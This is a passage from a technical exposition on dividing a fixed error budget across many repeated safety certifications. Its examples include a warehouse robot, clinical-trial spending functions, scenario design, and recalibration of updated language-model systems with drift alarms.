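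If a search has a fixed maximum number of rounds, its error budget can be divided using a finite sum instead of an infinite series. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, solve small scenario problems first and larger ones only if the resulting design fails its validation test. They keep δ/2 for the last round, which solves the full-size problem and needs no validation, and divide the other δ/2 among the earlier rounds in proportion to 1/k^α. Because the sum has finitely many terms, α can be 1, which gives the harmonic shares that failed above, or lower. In their simulations, α = 0.1 was close to optimal and gave a sample bound 5% to 15% lower than an earlier one based on an infinite sum.

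For 520 certificates, an exponent of 0.1 gives shares that fall from 3.2×10⁻⁵ to 1.7×10⁻⁵, which is nearly an equal division. Favouring the early rounds makes sense for Chamanbaz and colleagues, whose algorithm designed a hard-disk controller in four to six rounds on average out of a permitted 20 or 30. The robot's operator expects to carry out all 520 tests and has no such reason to favour the early ones. The algorithm also stops at the first design that passes, so it can return a bad design only once, and the probability that it does so is exactly the sum of the probabilities for the separate rounds. A deployment can produce several wrong certificates, so the sum is only an upper bound on the probability of at least one.

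### Spending functions in clinical trials

Medical statisticians developed a more flexible way to divide an error budget. A monitoring board examines a clinical trial's results several times while patients are still joining, and each look adds to the chance that a useless drug will appear effective. Pocock (1977) and O'Brien and Fleming (1979) worked out stricter thresholds for these looks, but both methods required the board to fix the number of looks in advance.

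DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe how this went wrong in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. The monitoring board planned seven meetings with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth, the test statistic of 2.82 exceeded the threshold of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the thresholds assumed an equal number of deaths between meetings, but the meetings had been scheduled by calendar date. Nobody could say which threshold would have applied if the board had called an extra meeting.

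*Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) replaced the list of thresholds with a spending function α*(t). Here t is the fraction of the planned information that has come in, such as the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. The function rises from 0 at t = 0 to the full error level α at t = 1. When the board looks at time t_k, it may spend α*(t_k) − α*(t_(k−1)), the function's increase since the last look. The threshold therefore depends on the current and past looks, but not on how many will follow. The board must choose the function before monitoring starts.

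The shape of the function determines when the budget goes:

- α ln(1 + (e − 1)t) gives thresholds similar to Pocock's and spends 62% of the budget by the halfway point.
- 2 − 2Φ(z/√t) gives thresholds similar to O'Brien and Fleming's. Φ is the normal distribution function and z the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. With α = 0.05, this function spends less than 0.006 by halfway.
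- αt, a straight line, spends evenly.

SAS's *Error Spending Methods*, a manual page for statistical software, also lists powers αt^ρ, which save more for later as ρ grows.

If t is the elapsed fraction of the robot's 520 weeks, the straight line gives equal shares, and the Pocock-like function gives shares that fall gradually from 3.3×10⁻⁵ to 1.2×10⁻⁵. The O'Brien–Fleming-like function is unusable because the robot can't start work without its first certificate, and this function leaves a total of about 4×10⁻¹⁶ for the entire first year. Spending so little early suits a trial, where the first patients may be unrepresentative and the trial continues unless the board stops it.

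A spending function is most useful to an operator who recertifies at irregular intervals. With a linear spending function, a certificate issued two days after the previous one gets a share of 5.5×10⁻⁶, and one issued after three weeks gets 5.8×10⁻⁵. The clock has to start before the first certificate, for instance a week earlier, because a certificate issued at time zero would get no error budget.

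#### Why certificates gain less than trials

Unlike certificates, the looks in a trial all test the same hypothesis, and each includes the data from earlier looks. The fourth and fifth of five equally spaced looks share four fifths of the final data, so their test statistics have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89. A useless drug that looks ineffective at the fourth look will rarely look effective at the fifth. The board can therefore use a more lenient threshold than the union bound gives. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives Pocock's threshold as a p-value of about 0.016 at each of five looks, for a total level of 0.05. The union bound would give 0.01, and five tests on separate data could each use 0.0102.

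Weekly certificates resemble the separate tests because each makes a new claim, about that week's controller in that week's warehouse, and rests on new runs. The only possible gain is the half percent of the budget that the union bound wastes when errors are independent. *The Online Closure Principle* (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2023) describes a schedule called Online-Šidák that recovers this half percent by using levels of 1 − (1 − δ)^γ_k, where the weights γ_k add up to 1. The operator could get correlation like that in a trial only by pooling all runs since the first week, which makes sense only if neither the robot nor the warehouse has changed.

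The two kinds of repetition can occur together. *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* corrects separately for the number of treatments and for repeated looks at each one. If the robot's engineers check the runs several times within a week and might issue the certificate early, the schedule sets β_k for the week, and a spending function can divide it among the checks.

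### Unequal shares and shares that follow events

The union bound holds even if the shares don't follow a smooth curve. Fischer and colleagues describe alpha-spending as an online version of the weighted Bonferroni method, which gives some hypotheses more of the error level than others.

Suppose the school groups, whose weeks had a penalty weight of 5, visit the warehouse in 40 of the 520 weeks. A sensible division gives each of those weeks a fifth of the normal share. The normal share is then 0.01/488, or 2.05×10⁻⁵, and the share for a school week is 4.1×10⁻⁶. Because the number of runs depends on ln(1/β_k), making shares inversely proportional to harm minimizes expected harm for a given total number of runs. By the same logic, weeks in which runs cost ten times as much, for instance because they take place on the real floor instead of in a simulator, should get ten times the share.

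The operator doesn't have to settle all of this on the first day. Given everything that has happened before week k, fresh runs keep the chance of a wrong certificate that week at or below β_k, even if the operator chose β_k the evening before in response to earlier results. Averaging over all possible histories gives

P(at least one wrong certificate) ≤ E[β_1 + β_2 + …] ≤ δ,

as long as the shares add up to at most δ in every history that could occur. The operator has to fix β_k before seeing any of the new runs. If the warehouse closes unexpectedly for two weeks and the tests never take place, their shares are free for later certificates.

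The robot's operator can safely bring a certificate forward because of a worrying result, since the new test doesn't include the runs that produced it. Clinical trials allow less freedom in timing. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* notes that the Lan–DeMets method needs the timing of interim looks at the data to be independent of the results. DeMets and Lan report that someone who tries hard to abuse a spending function by timing the looks can double the error rate, although the rate barely rises with the common functions.

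### Getting budget back after a pass

Any share of the error budget assigned to a week when the robot is safe enough is wasted. The operator can't identify those weeks, but some methods use the test results to recover part of the wasted budget.

The most extreme method is the fixed-sequence test. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) describes it as testing each hypothesis at the full level, in a set order, and stopping for good at the first one it fails to reject. The robot could then be tested every week with a β of 0.01, and the total over ten years would still be only 0.01. In the first week when the robot is too risky, it either gets a wrong certificate, with a chance of at most 0.01, or fails and never gets another certificate. But even a safe robot with a risk of 0.1%, ten times better than required, fails the 459-run test 37% of the time, so its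 certification would end after about three weeks on average.

The fallback procedure is less harsh. Each test gets its own share, plus the whole level of the previous test if the robot passed that one. With equal shares, ten passes in a row raise the level from 1.9×10⁻⁵ to 2.1×10⁻⁴, and a failure returns it to 1.9×10⁻⁵. *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (2026) confirms that the conventional fallback procedure limits the chance of any false rejection however the tests depend on one another. In simulations in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, the online version had almost no more power than plain alpha-spending when the real effects were evenly spread, but noticeably more when they clustered at the start. Here a real effect is a week in which the robot is safe, and a well-built robot is safe nearly every week from the first, so recovering budget suits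 certificates much better than it suits most research.

Fischer and colleagues' closed alpha-spending fits certificates best. The operator divides the error budget δ into a list of shares, each no larger than the one before, and moves to the next share only when a test fails. A certificate can be wrong only in a week when the robot is too risky. If no certificate has been wrong before the j-th risky week, the robot has failed in every earlier risky week, and each failure moved the operator down the list. The operator has therefore reached the j-th share or a later one, so the chance that the first wrong certificate comes in that week is at most the j-th share. The shares add up to at most δ, so the chance of ever issuing a wrong certificate is also at most δ.

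Fischer and colleagues prove this for hypotheses that don't depend on the data and for valid p-values, meaning that a true hypothesis gets a p-value of x or less with a probability of at most x. The p-values don't need to be independent. A certificate's hypothesis may depend on earlier data if the engineers redesigned the controller after last month's results. The argument still works with fresh runs, because each week's error limit then holds regardless of earlier results. Fresh runs also keep the expected number of wrong certificates at or below δ/(1 − β_1), which is barely more than δ. The other condition is that every failed test counts, including one that the engineers blame on a faulty sensor after seeing the result.

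How much the method helps depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the operator divides δ = 0.01 into 100 equal shares of 10⁻⁴, five times the ordinary equal share. Certification can continue at this level until the hundredth failed test. A robot with a risk of 0.01% fails about 9% of these longer tests, or about 46 in ten years, so it uses fewer than half the shares. A robot with a risk of 0.1% fails 60% of them and uses all the shares in just over three years. The operator therefore needs either a robot about a hundred times safer than the certificate states or a test that permits a few failures before adopting the method.

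### When the deployment outlives the plan

Operators often keep using a machine past its planned life if it still works, but equal shares over ten years leave no error budget for year eleven. Spending functions have the same limit. In SAS's formulas, the function stays at its full value once the information reaches the planned total, so a trial that continues past that point has no error budget left. Lan and DeMets designed their method partly for trials that slow recruitment might extend, but the board has to revise the planned total before it uses up the budget.

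The best protection against a robot staying in service longer than expected is to hold part of the budget in reserve. The operator can give half the budget to the first ten years, a quarter to the next ten, an eighth to the ten after that, and so on, with equal weekly shares within each decade. The weekly share starts at 9.6×10⁻⁶ and halves every ten years, so the budget never runs out. Each halving adds only about 69 clean runs per certificate, which is little extra work for not having to predict when the robot will retire.

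An operator who started with 520 equal shares can change the remaining shares later. After five years, half the budget, 0.005, remains. If the operator now expects the deployment to last 15 years in total, dividing that remainder equally among the 520 certificates still to come gives each 9.6×10⁻⁶. The guarantee still holds because the new shares depend only on the past and stay within the total budget. The operator can extend the schedule even in the last week of year ten by splitting the final share equally among that week's certificate and another 520. Each certificate then gets 3.7×10⁻⁸ and needs about 620 more runs.

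When each certificate is tested on fresh runs, a little of the error budget remains after the last share has been used. The exact limit on the chance of a wrong certificate is 0.00995 rather than 0.01. The difference is about 5×10⁻⁵, which is half a percent of the budget and more than two and a half of the old weekly shares. Spread over ten more years, it allows an error probability of 9.6×10⁻⁸ per certificate. This is enough to cover the robot for a second decade, but the tests must be much longer.

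If those tests are too long, the operator must accept a larger total. A second budget of 0.01 for the second decade raises the limit for the twenty years to 0.02 and leaves the limit for the first ten years at 0.01. The operator should set the new total before the first test of year eleven and state it openly.

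## How many extra samples the guarantee costs

For the zero-failure test, a share of β_k requires

N = ln(1/β_k) / (−ln(1 − ε)) runs, rounded up.

For small ε, the number of clean runs needed is close to ln(1/β_k)/ε. Dividing the budget δ equally among K certificates changes ln(1/δ) to ln(1/δ) + ln K, so each certificate needs about (ln K)/ε more runs than if the whole budget went to it alone. The robot has 520 weekly certificates, and ln 520 is 6.25, which adds 622 runs and raises the weekly test from 459 clean runs to 1,081. With 2.4 times as many runs, the operator lowers the limit on the chance of at least one wrong certificate in ten years from 99.46% to 1%.

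Cutting the ten-year budget from 0.01 to one in a million raises the number of runs needed each week to 1,997, less than twice the original number. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 instead raises it to 10,854, about ten times the original number, because the number of runs is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

The total number of runs over the deployment, unlike the number per certificate, grows slightly faster than K, at about K·ln(K/δ)/ε. If the operator certified daily instead of weekly, each of the 3,650 certificates would need 1,275 runs, only 18% more than a weekly one, but the ten-year total would rise from 562,120 runs to about 4.65 million. Most of that increase comes from the additional tests and very little from each test's smaller share of δ, so certifying less often, where drift allows it, saves far more runs than refining the schedule for dividing δ.

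### The schedules compared

The table gives the number of clean runs for the robot under each spending schedule, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The first row is for an undivided budget.

| Schedule | 1st certificate | 52nd | 520th | Total for 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 every week | 459 | 459 | 459 | 238,680 |
| Equal shares | 1,081 | 1,081 | 1,081 | 562,120 |
| Exponent 1.1 | 693 | 1,126 | 1,378 | 660,000 |
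| Logarithmic | 529 | 1,202 | 1,520 | 720,000 |
| Inverse-square | 508 | 1,295 | 1,753 | 809,000 |
| Halving | 528 | 4,045 | 36,322 | 9.6 million |

An operator who doesn't know when the deployment will end needs 17% more runs than with equal shares under the 1.1 schedule, 28% more under the logarithmic one, 44% more under the inverse-square one and 17 times as many under halving. Under halving, each new certificate needs 69 more runs than the last, whereas under the inverse-square schedule the test grows by 138 runs each time the number of certificates doubles. The choice among the other three schedules matters much less than avoiding halving. Recovering the half percent of the budget that the union bound wastes, as the Online-Šidák schedule does, reduces the weekly test only from 1,081 runs to 1,080.

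Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use the inverse-square schedule to tune a simulated robot arm. Before each experiment, their software draws random noise values and takes the largest as a limit on the measurement noise. They allow the noise to exceed each limit with a probability of up to 0.1 and accept a total chance of 0.001 that any limit fails this requirement. With one performance measure and one constraint, their formula requires 94 noise samples for the first experiment and 201 for the 200th. These samples are easy to obtain because a computer generates them from an assumed noise model.

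### The price of passing

A longer zero-failure test also turns away more good controllers. The robot with a true risk of 0.1%, which passes 459 runs 63% of the time, passes 1,081 runs only 34% of the time. An operator who needs a certificate most weeks has to permit some failures, and has to fix their number, m, before the test. The condition is then

Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β_k, summed over i = 0, 1, …, m.

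With equal shares, permitting one failure takes 1,348 runs, and the robot passes 61% of the time. Permitting two failures takes 1,575 runs and raises the chance of passing to 79%. Dividing the budget therefore nearly triples the number of runs if the operator wants to keep roughly the same chance of passing as in the uncorrected test. The figure of 2.4 applies only to a robot that hardly ever fails a run.

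### Designing and certifying on the same samples

The condition for a test with m permitted failures is also the scenario bound for a design with d = m + 1 variables. A computer can find the smallest N by trial. For a quick estimate, Alamo and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever

N ≥ (1/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d − 1 + √(2(d − 1) ln(1/β))).

The next table compares the numbers from the exact sum with those from this formula, for ε = 0.01.

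| Variables d | Exact, β = 0.01 | Exact, β = 0.01/520 | Increase | Formula, same two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 1,081 | 136% | 461 and 1,086 |
| 3 | 838 | 1,575 | 88% | 1,090 and 1,945 |
| 10 | 1,874 | 2,850 | 52% | 2,271 and 3,384 |
| 100 | 12,460 | 14,635 | 17% | 13,381 and 15,623 |

The percentage increase in samples falls as d grows because a complicated design needs many samples at any confidence level, and ln K is small compared with d. The formula shows the same pattern, with increases of 49% for ten variables and 17% for a hundred. The number of extra samples still rises, from 622 for one variable to 2,175 for a hundred, because d and ln(1/β) appear together under the square root.

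Looser formulas are common in the literature and can waste more samples than dividing the budget adds. Zieglmeier and colleagues use N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), which gives the 5,206 samples quoted earlier for the compensator with three variables. The exact sum needs about 2,900. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) has an example with 11 variables, ε = 0.005 and β = 10⁻¹². A similar formula gives 15,053 samples for this example, Alamo and colleagues' formula gives 12,228, and a numerical search gives 10,440.

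All these numbers grow with d, even when far fewer than d samples determine the design. Compression bounds replace d with the number of samples that suffice to reproduce the design, and they also cover nonconvex problems. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) proves a compression bound that is very close to an existing one but does not require its non-degeneracy assumption, a technical condition that can be hard to check.

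Samples used to solve a design problem take much more computing time than samples used only to test the result. In Calafiore's example, which plans the inputs for an uncertain system, solving the problem took about 173 seconds with 2,000 scenarios and 2,790 seconds with 10,440, or 16 times as long for 5.2 times as many scenarios. At that rate of growth, the 52% increase in samples for a ten-variable design would double the solving time.

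Calafiore avoids most of this extra work by designing with only 2,000 scenarios and then testing the design on 63,000 new ones. The design may fail at most 220 of them. If it fails more, the software starts again with new samples. The test took 3.16 seconds, and the whole procedure averaged 1.27 rounds and 224 seconds. This procedure can meet the smaller share of the confidence budget by adding test samples. By Calafiore's simplified formula, dividing β by 520 adds about 13,900 test samples, which would take less than a second.

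### Simulated runs and field data

When test runs are this easy to produce, the operator hardly needs a schedule. Calafiore's β of 10⁻¹² is typical of scenario design, and 520 certificates at that level have a combined chance of error of at most 5.2×10⁻¹⁰. The robot's zero-failure test needs 2,750 simulated runs a week to reach that level. An operator who can run that many could issue ten billion certificates before the bound on their combined chance of error reached 0.01.

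If the test has to use the robot's ordinary work in the real warehouse, at 1,000 runs a week, the 459 runs of the uncorrected test take a little over three days. The 1,081 runs of the corrected test take seven and a half days, so the week is over before the certificate is ready. Several identical robots could share the work if they all face the same conditions. Otherwise the operator has to accept a higher ε or certify less often. Field tests also expose people to a controller that is not yet certified.

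In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train a new controller in a simulator but test it on field data from the controller already in service. Both controllers choose their actions partly at random, so the software can weight each recorded run by the probability that the new controller would take the same actions, divided by the probability that the old one would. The weighted average estimates the new controller's expected safety cost before it runs in the field. The test uses no simulated data, so an inaccurate simulator can't invalidate it.

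The amount of field data a test needs depends on ln(1/β_k), as before, and on the slack, which is the distance between the permitted cost and the new controller's expected cost. When random variation dominates, the data needed grow with the variance divided by the square of the slack, so a controller with half the slack needs about four times as many runs. Tangri and Calliess start from shares of δ/(k(k + 1)) with δ = 0.075. Under those shares alone, the logarithm is 4.6 times as large at the 520th test as at the first. By then, allowing for an unlimited series of updates has increased the data needed per test about as much as halving the slack would, and a poor simulator tends to produce controllers with less slack.

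Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated benchmarks. They used one version of each environment to represent the real world and a deliberately optimistic version for training. Over 20 repetitions, the deployed controllers stayed within the lifetime guarantee, with data budgets of one million to ten million time steps. Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as the method's main limitation. They also assume that the real environment doesn't change, so the guarantee does not yet cover a warehouse where conditions change over time.

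### When the number of runs is fixed

Some operators can't extend the test at all. With N fixed, a clean test certifies a risk of

ε = 1 − β_k^(1/N),

which is roughly ln(1/β_k)/N. A thousand clean runs certify 0.0046 at β = 0.01 and 0.0108 with equal shares of the ten-year budget, so the robot narrowly misses its 1% target. At the 520th certificate, the same thousand runs certify 0.0152 under the logarithmic schedule, 0.0175 under the inverse-square one and 0.31 under halving. An operator who insists on 1% with a thousand runs can issue 231 certificates with equal shares, enough for almost four and a half years.

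Here too, the certified risk rises less for designs with many variables. Dividing the budget by 520 raises it from 0.01 to 0.0152 with ten variables and 1,874 samples, but only to 0.0117 with a hundred variables and 12,460 samples.

If the operator can change neither N nor ε, the chance of getting a certificate has to fall. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates this for AI systems that a regulator withdraws and audits again before each return to service. There are 24 audits of 400 tasks each, with a permitted failure rate of 5% and a total error budget of 0.05. An acceptable system fails 2% of its tasks. When each audit's share of the error budget was half the previous one's, acceptable systems passed only 21% of their audits, and almost none passed after the fifteenth. From the 26th audit on, even 400 successes out of 400 would not be enough to pass.

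deVadoss concludes that halving starves the deployment and compares it with two alternatives. Repeating the 0.05 test each time passed 94% of acceptable systems, but when the unacceptable systems sat exactly at the 5% limit, 23% of the simulated histories contained a false certificate. Alpha-investing passed 92%, with a false certificate in 34% of histories. This comparison makes a deployment-wide guarantee look worse than it is, because halving is the most wasteful of the usual schedules. Equal shares of 0.05/24 would permit eight failures per audit, and an acceptable system would pass 59% of the time with the same protection against any false certificate. Larger audits would raise that further.

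### Estimating an average

The sample sizes so far are small because the tests only ask whether a rare event is rare enough. Estimating an average to within a fixed error takes many more samples. For quantities between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of S independent samples misses the true mean by more than η with a probability of at most 2e^(−2η²S). The engineers therefore need

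S ≥ ln(2/β) / (2η²).

Estimating the robot's risk to within 0.01 in this way takes 26,492 runs at β = 0.01 and 57,761 with equal shares, compared with 459 and 1,081 for the zero-failure test. The budget affects the number of runs through the same logarithm, so the increase is again modest. But reducing the error to 0.001 multiplies the number of runs by a hundred, while reducing ε to 0.001 in the zero-failure test multiplies it by ten.

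Part of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a quantity that varies as much as possible. An event that happens once in a thousand runs varies very little, and methods that use this fact need fewer samples. They help much less with an average such as the robot's typical clearance from shelves, because clearance varies more from run to run. If the safety requirement concerns such an average, the operator should expect greater precision to require far more extra samples than greater confidence.

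### Learning the sample size from earlier designs

Scenario bounds assume the worst about how many samples determine a design. An operator who solves a similar problem every week could instead learn from the earlier solutions how many samples are enough. Berger and Jungers, in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, turn this idea into an algorithm. When exactly d samples always determine the design, its risk follows a known probability distribution, the beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. They replace d with an unknown number θ and estimate it as they go:

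1. Solve the week's problem with N samples and measure the risk of the solution.
2. Find the θ that makes all the risks measured so far most likely, given the sample sizes used.
3. For the next problem, choose the smallest N for which the fitted distribution gives the required chance that the risk is at most ε.

They prove that if the number of determining samples is constant, θ converges to it, and N eventually stays within one of the best possible value. For other problems they rely on experiments, all with ε = 0.1 and a target that 90% of solutions have a risk below ε. Two problems, with 1 and 20 determining samples, met the target or came very close over 1,000 steps. A problem with 400 variables met it under one distribution of the uncertainty but missed it under another, where the number of determining samples varied widely. The algorithm cannot yet detect such cases.

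In the path-planning example with moving obstacles, each earlier solution gets a weight equal to its step number. The designs met the 90% target over 100 steps, but in a long deployment the estimate would respond slowly to a new warehouse layout, because by week 520 solutions from the most recent year would have only 19% of the total weight.

The method also requires knowing the risk of every solution, and the analysis doesn't count the samples needed to measure it. For the problems with 400 variables, Berger and Jungers drew 10,000 extra samples per solution to estimate the risk to within 0.025. They argue that this is worthwhile when samples are easy to get and the design problem is very slow to solve, as it can be for non-convex problems. For a robot tested in a real warehouse, measuring the risk would take more testing than the method saves.

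For the robot, a 90% success rate would allow 52 of 520 designs to exceed the permitted risk. Setting the algorithm's allowed error to 0.01/520 instead of 0.1 would not solve this, because an event of that probability happens about once in 52,000 designs and the operator will see only 520. The required N would depend on the far tail of the fitted distribution, where there would be no data to check it. Small errors in θ also matter more in the tail. If ten samples determine the design but the software estimates nine, the chance of exceeding the permitted risk rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 when the allowed error is 0.1, but roughly triples when it is 0.01/520. The convergence theorem also does not limit how many designs are too risky before the estimate settles.

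The operator can still use a learned sample size for the design, where a bad guess only wastes time, and then certify the result with 1,081 fresh runs. The guarantee then depends only on those runs, not on what the software has learned.

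## Retries, system updates and reused data

A set of 1,081 fresh runs protects the operator only if the engineers decide what they are testing before they make the runs. In practice, each attempt depends on the result of the last. The engineers change the robot's software and try again after a failure, or start work on a faster version after a pass. Nobody can say in advance how many attempts there will be in ten years or which software each one will test. The error budget can still hold if the engineers make their choices in the right order.

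### The conditional union bound

The union bound still holds when the operator sets each share, and the engineers make every other choice before a test, in response to earlier results. Let H_k be everything the engineers know just before they draw the sample for attempt k. Suppose they use H_k to choose the controller, the number of runs, the rule for passing and the share β_k, and only then draw the sample. Suppose also that, whatever H_k contains, the chance that attempt k produces a wrong certificate is at most β_k, and that the shares add up to at most δ in every possible history. Then the chance of ever producing a wrong certificate is at most δ.

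To prove this, let I_k equal 1 if attempt k produces a wrong certificate and 0 if it doesn't. For the first R attempts,

P(at least one wrong certificate) ≤ E[I_1 + … + I_R]

= E[P(I_1 = 1 | H_1) + … + P(I_R = 1 | H_R)]

≤ E[β_1 + … + β_R] ≤ δ.

The first line is the union bound. The second takes each average in two stages, first over the new sample with the history held fixed, then over all possible histories. The third uses the two conditions on the shares. Since R can be as large as we like, the bound also covers an endless series of attempts. If the operator stops after a random number of attempts, we treat the attempts that never happen as having no share and no error.

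The proof holds even if attempts depend on one another, so a bad result in March can lead to a redesign in April and a longer test in May. Fresh runs automatically meet the condition on β_k, but a sample that the engineers used to help choose the controller does not.

The engineers must also fix the share in advance. Suppose they plan 1,081 runs at a share of 0.000019, but if a violation occurs after run 459, they call it a 459-run test and deduct 0.01 from the budget instead. A robot with a risk just above 1% then gets a wrong certificate about 1% of the time. The average deduction is only about 0.00012, because they deduct the larger share only when the shorter test succeeds, which is rare. The ledger would appear to be in order, but the true chance of error would be about 80 times the average deduction.

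### A protocol for changing the system

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, build a complete operating procedure on this bound. Their system answers questions with a language model that consults several private document collections. It scores every answer on a fixed list and returns the set of answers that score well enough. A "miss" is a set that leaves out the correct answer. Each certificate limits the miss rate of one configuration, meaning one combination of model, documents, search software and score threshold. Operators may change any of these as often as they like if they follow three rules:

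1. Choose the next configuration first, using any past results, and then draw fresh questions to calibrate it.
2. Charge every certificate attempt to one total budget, including attempts that the operator computes and then discards.
3. Fix the configuration, the threshold and the certified limit before the next question arrives.

For the certificate, the operator scores the correct answers to n new questions and sets the threshold at the kth best score. With n = 100 and k = 91, nine correct answers fall outside the threshold. The certified limit on the miss rate comes from the same binomial sum as for a test that permits nine failures in 100 runs. At a share of 0.0125, this limit is 17.5%, although the target miss rate is 10%.

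Dubey and Huo calculate that without the second rule, an operator who issues 100 independent certificates at 5% each has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one wrong. Dividing the same 5% among the certificates lowers that chance to 4.9%, with either equal or inverse-square shares. A single certificate that the operator never renews stays at 5% however long it is in use, as long as conditions don't change.

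#### Adding an alarm

The operator also needs to notice when misses exceed the certified limit. For this, Dubey and Huo use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the operator can check at any time. It starts at 1, grows with misses and shrinks with correct sets, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 1/δ_e. The measure keeps running when the configuration changes. Their composition theorem gives

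P(a false alarm ever sounds) ≤ δ_e + δ_cal,

where δ_cal is the total budget for certificates. An alarm is false if no correctly certified configuration has exceeded its limit.

The proof uses a hypothetical copy of the measure that drops to zero as soon as a wrong certificate enters service. As long as the certificates in use are correct, the copy can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/δ_e with probability at most δ_e. The real measure differs from the copy only if some certificate was wrong, and the conditional union bound limits the probability of that to δ_cal. Neither bound depends on how many times the operator changes the system. If each budget is 2.5%, the alarm level is 40 and the total budget is 5%.

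A simulation covered 5,000 deployments, with 100 changes each and 5% for each budget. When the certificates split their 5% equally, an alarm or a wrong certificate occurred in 4.9% of the deployments, within the permitted 10%. That figure was 99.2% when each certificate used the full 5%. A separate test replayed recorded scores from the language model Qwen2.5 on exam questions. The alarm sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift in subject matter, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. The configuration stayed the same during the replays, so they support the alarm but provide little evidence about updates.

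#### Swapping the model

In one experiment, Dubey and Huo tested an update by replacing a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with a weaker one of 0.5 billion. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% when they calibrated the new model on fresh questions, but rose to 15.4% when they set the threshold from the old model's scores. The weaker model gives correct answers worse scores, so the old threshold was too strict and excluded more of them.

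The alarm did not go off in any of the 200 runs with the inherited threshold, because the miss rate of 15.4% was above the 10% target but below the certified limit of 17.5%. An operator who relies on the alarm alone could therefore overlook this mistake. In the opposite swap, from the weaker model to the stronger one, the inherited threshold was too loose but safe by luck, and the miss rate fell to 5.4%, compared with 7.5% after fresh calibration. The size of the effect depends on how differently the two models score. With a pair of older, more similar models, the miss rate was 13.7% with the inherited threshold and 13.1% with a fresh one.

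#### Moves that break the guarantee

Dubey and Huo rule out five practices, including calibrating one model and deploying another, and comparing several candidates on a set of questions and then certifying the winner on the same set. In their simulation, reusing the questions gave the winner an average miss rate of 12.5% with five candidates and 15.9% with 100, against a target of 10%. With 100 candidates, using fresh questions to certify the winner brought the rate down to 9.9%.

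An operator who wants to choose after seeing the data can still name all the candidates beforehand and give each its own part of the share. For the warehouse robot, choosing among 20 controllers this way raises the weekly test from 1,081 clean runs to 1,379. Choosing with old data and testing only the winner on new runs requires no extra runs, so it is usually the better option.

The third forbidden move is to set the certified limit, or anything else that affects a question, after seeing that question or its outcome. A monitor that did this raised false alarms in 15% of simulated deployments, three times its budget. The fourth is to search through calibration attempts without deducting them from the confidence budget. The last is to restart the alarm's evidence at 1 after each update without accounting for the added chance of a false alarm. The operator may restart it if they divide δ_e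 among the restarts.

Certificates can still expire under the protocol. Dubey and Huo allow the distribution of scores to change at each update but not between updates, so the operator must rely on the alarm to detect drift.

### Retrying until a test passes

If retries don't count against the confidence budget, engineers can keep testing a dangerous robot until it gets a certificate. A robot with a risk of 2% rarely passes the 459-run test, but it will pass eventually if they keep repeating the test, and its certificate will be wrong.

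Repeating a test at a constant level is sometimes sound, however. Calafiore's procedure of designing on 2,000 scenarios and checking on 63,000 new ones, known as repetitive scenario design, never lowers the error level between rounds. Let p be the chance that a round ends in a pass, and let b be the chance that it ends in a pass for a design that is too risky. The procedure returns a bad design in round j if the first j − 1 rounds fail and round j produces a bad pass. Adding up over all rounds gives

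b + (1 − p)b + (1 − p)²b + … = b/p.

Retrying multiplies the error chance of one round by 1/p, the average number of rounds. The conditional union bound gives the same result, because its proof requires only that the average total of the shares stay within δ.

The method depends on knowing that p, the chance that a design passes the check, isn't too small. Calafiore can guarantee this because every round draws new scenarios and produces a new design, and scenario theory limits how often such designs are bad. In the example with 11 variables and ε = 0.005, a design from 2,000 scenarios passes at least 10.4% of the time, so the average number of rounds is at most 9.64. None of 100 trials needed more than four rounds.

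In the same example, 63,000 runs are too few to guarantee the intended error bound of 10⁻¹². In the worst case, 58% of designs from 2,000 scenarios have a risk above 0.5%. A design just over that level has a probability of about 9×10⁻⁹ of passing the check, which allows at most 220 failures in the 63,000 runs. Multiplying these two probabilities together and then by 9.64 gives an overall error bound of about 5×10⁻⁸, far above the target. Calafiore chose the number of runs with a simplified formula and recommends verifying the result against the full bound. Meeting the target with the full bound takes about 106,000 runs, which would add only around two seconds to each round at the speed Calafiore reports.

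Engineers who retest the same robot after a failure can't use this argument. If the robot is too risky, every attempt has the same tiny chance of passing, and p has no useful lower limit. They need either a spending schedule for the retries or a cap on their number. If they cap attempts at three a week and give each a third of the weekly share, each test requires 1,190 clean runs instead of 1,081.

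### Slow decline through approved updates

A series of updates can make a system much worse even if every test gives the correct answer. The same problem occurs in non-inferiority drug trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the current one. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next, the small permitted losses add up, which drug researchers call "bio-creep".

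*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how to approve updates to diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software automatically under rules agreed in advance, but had not said what the rules should be. In the study, an update is acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) falls by more than 5 percentage points, and at least one improves.

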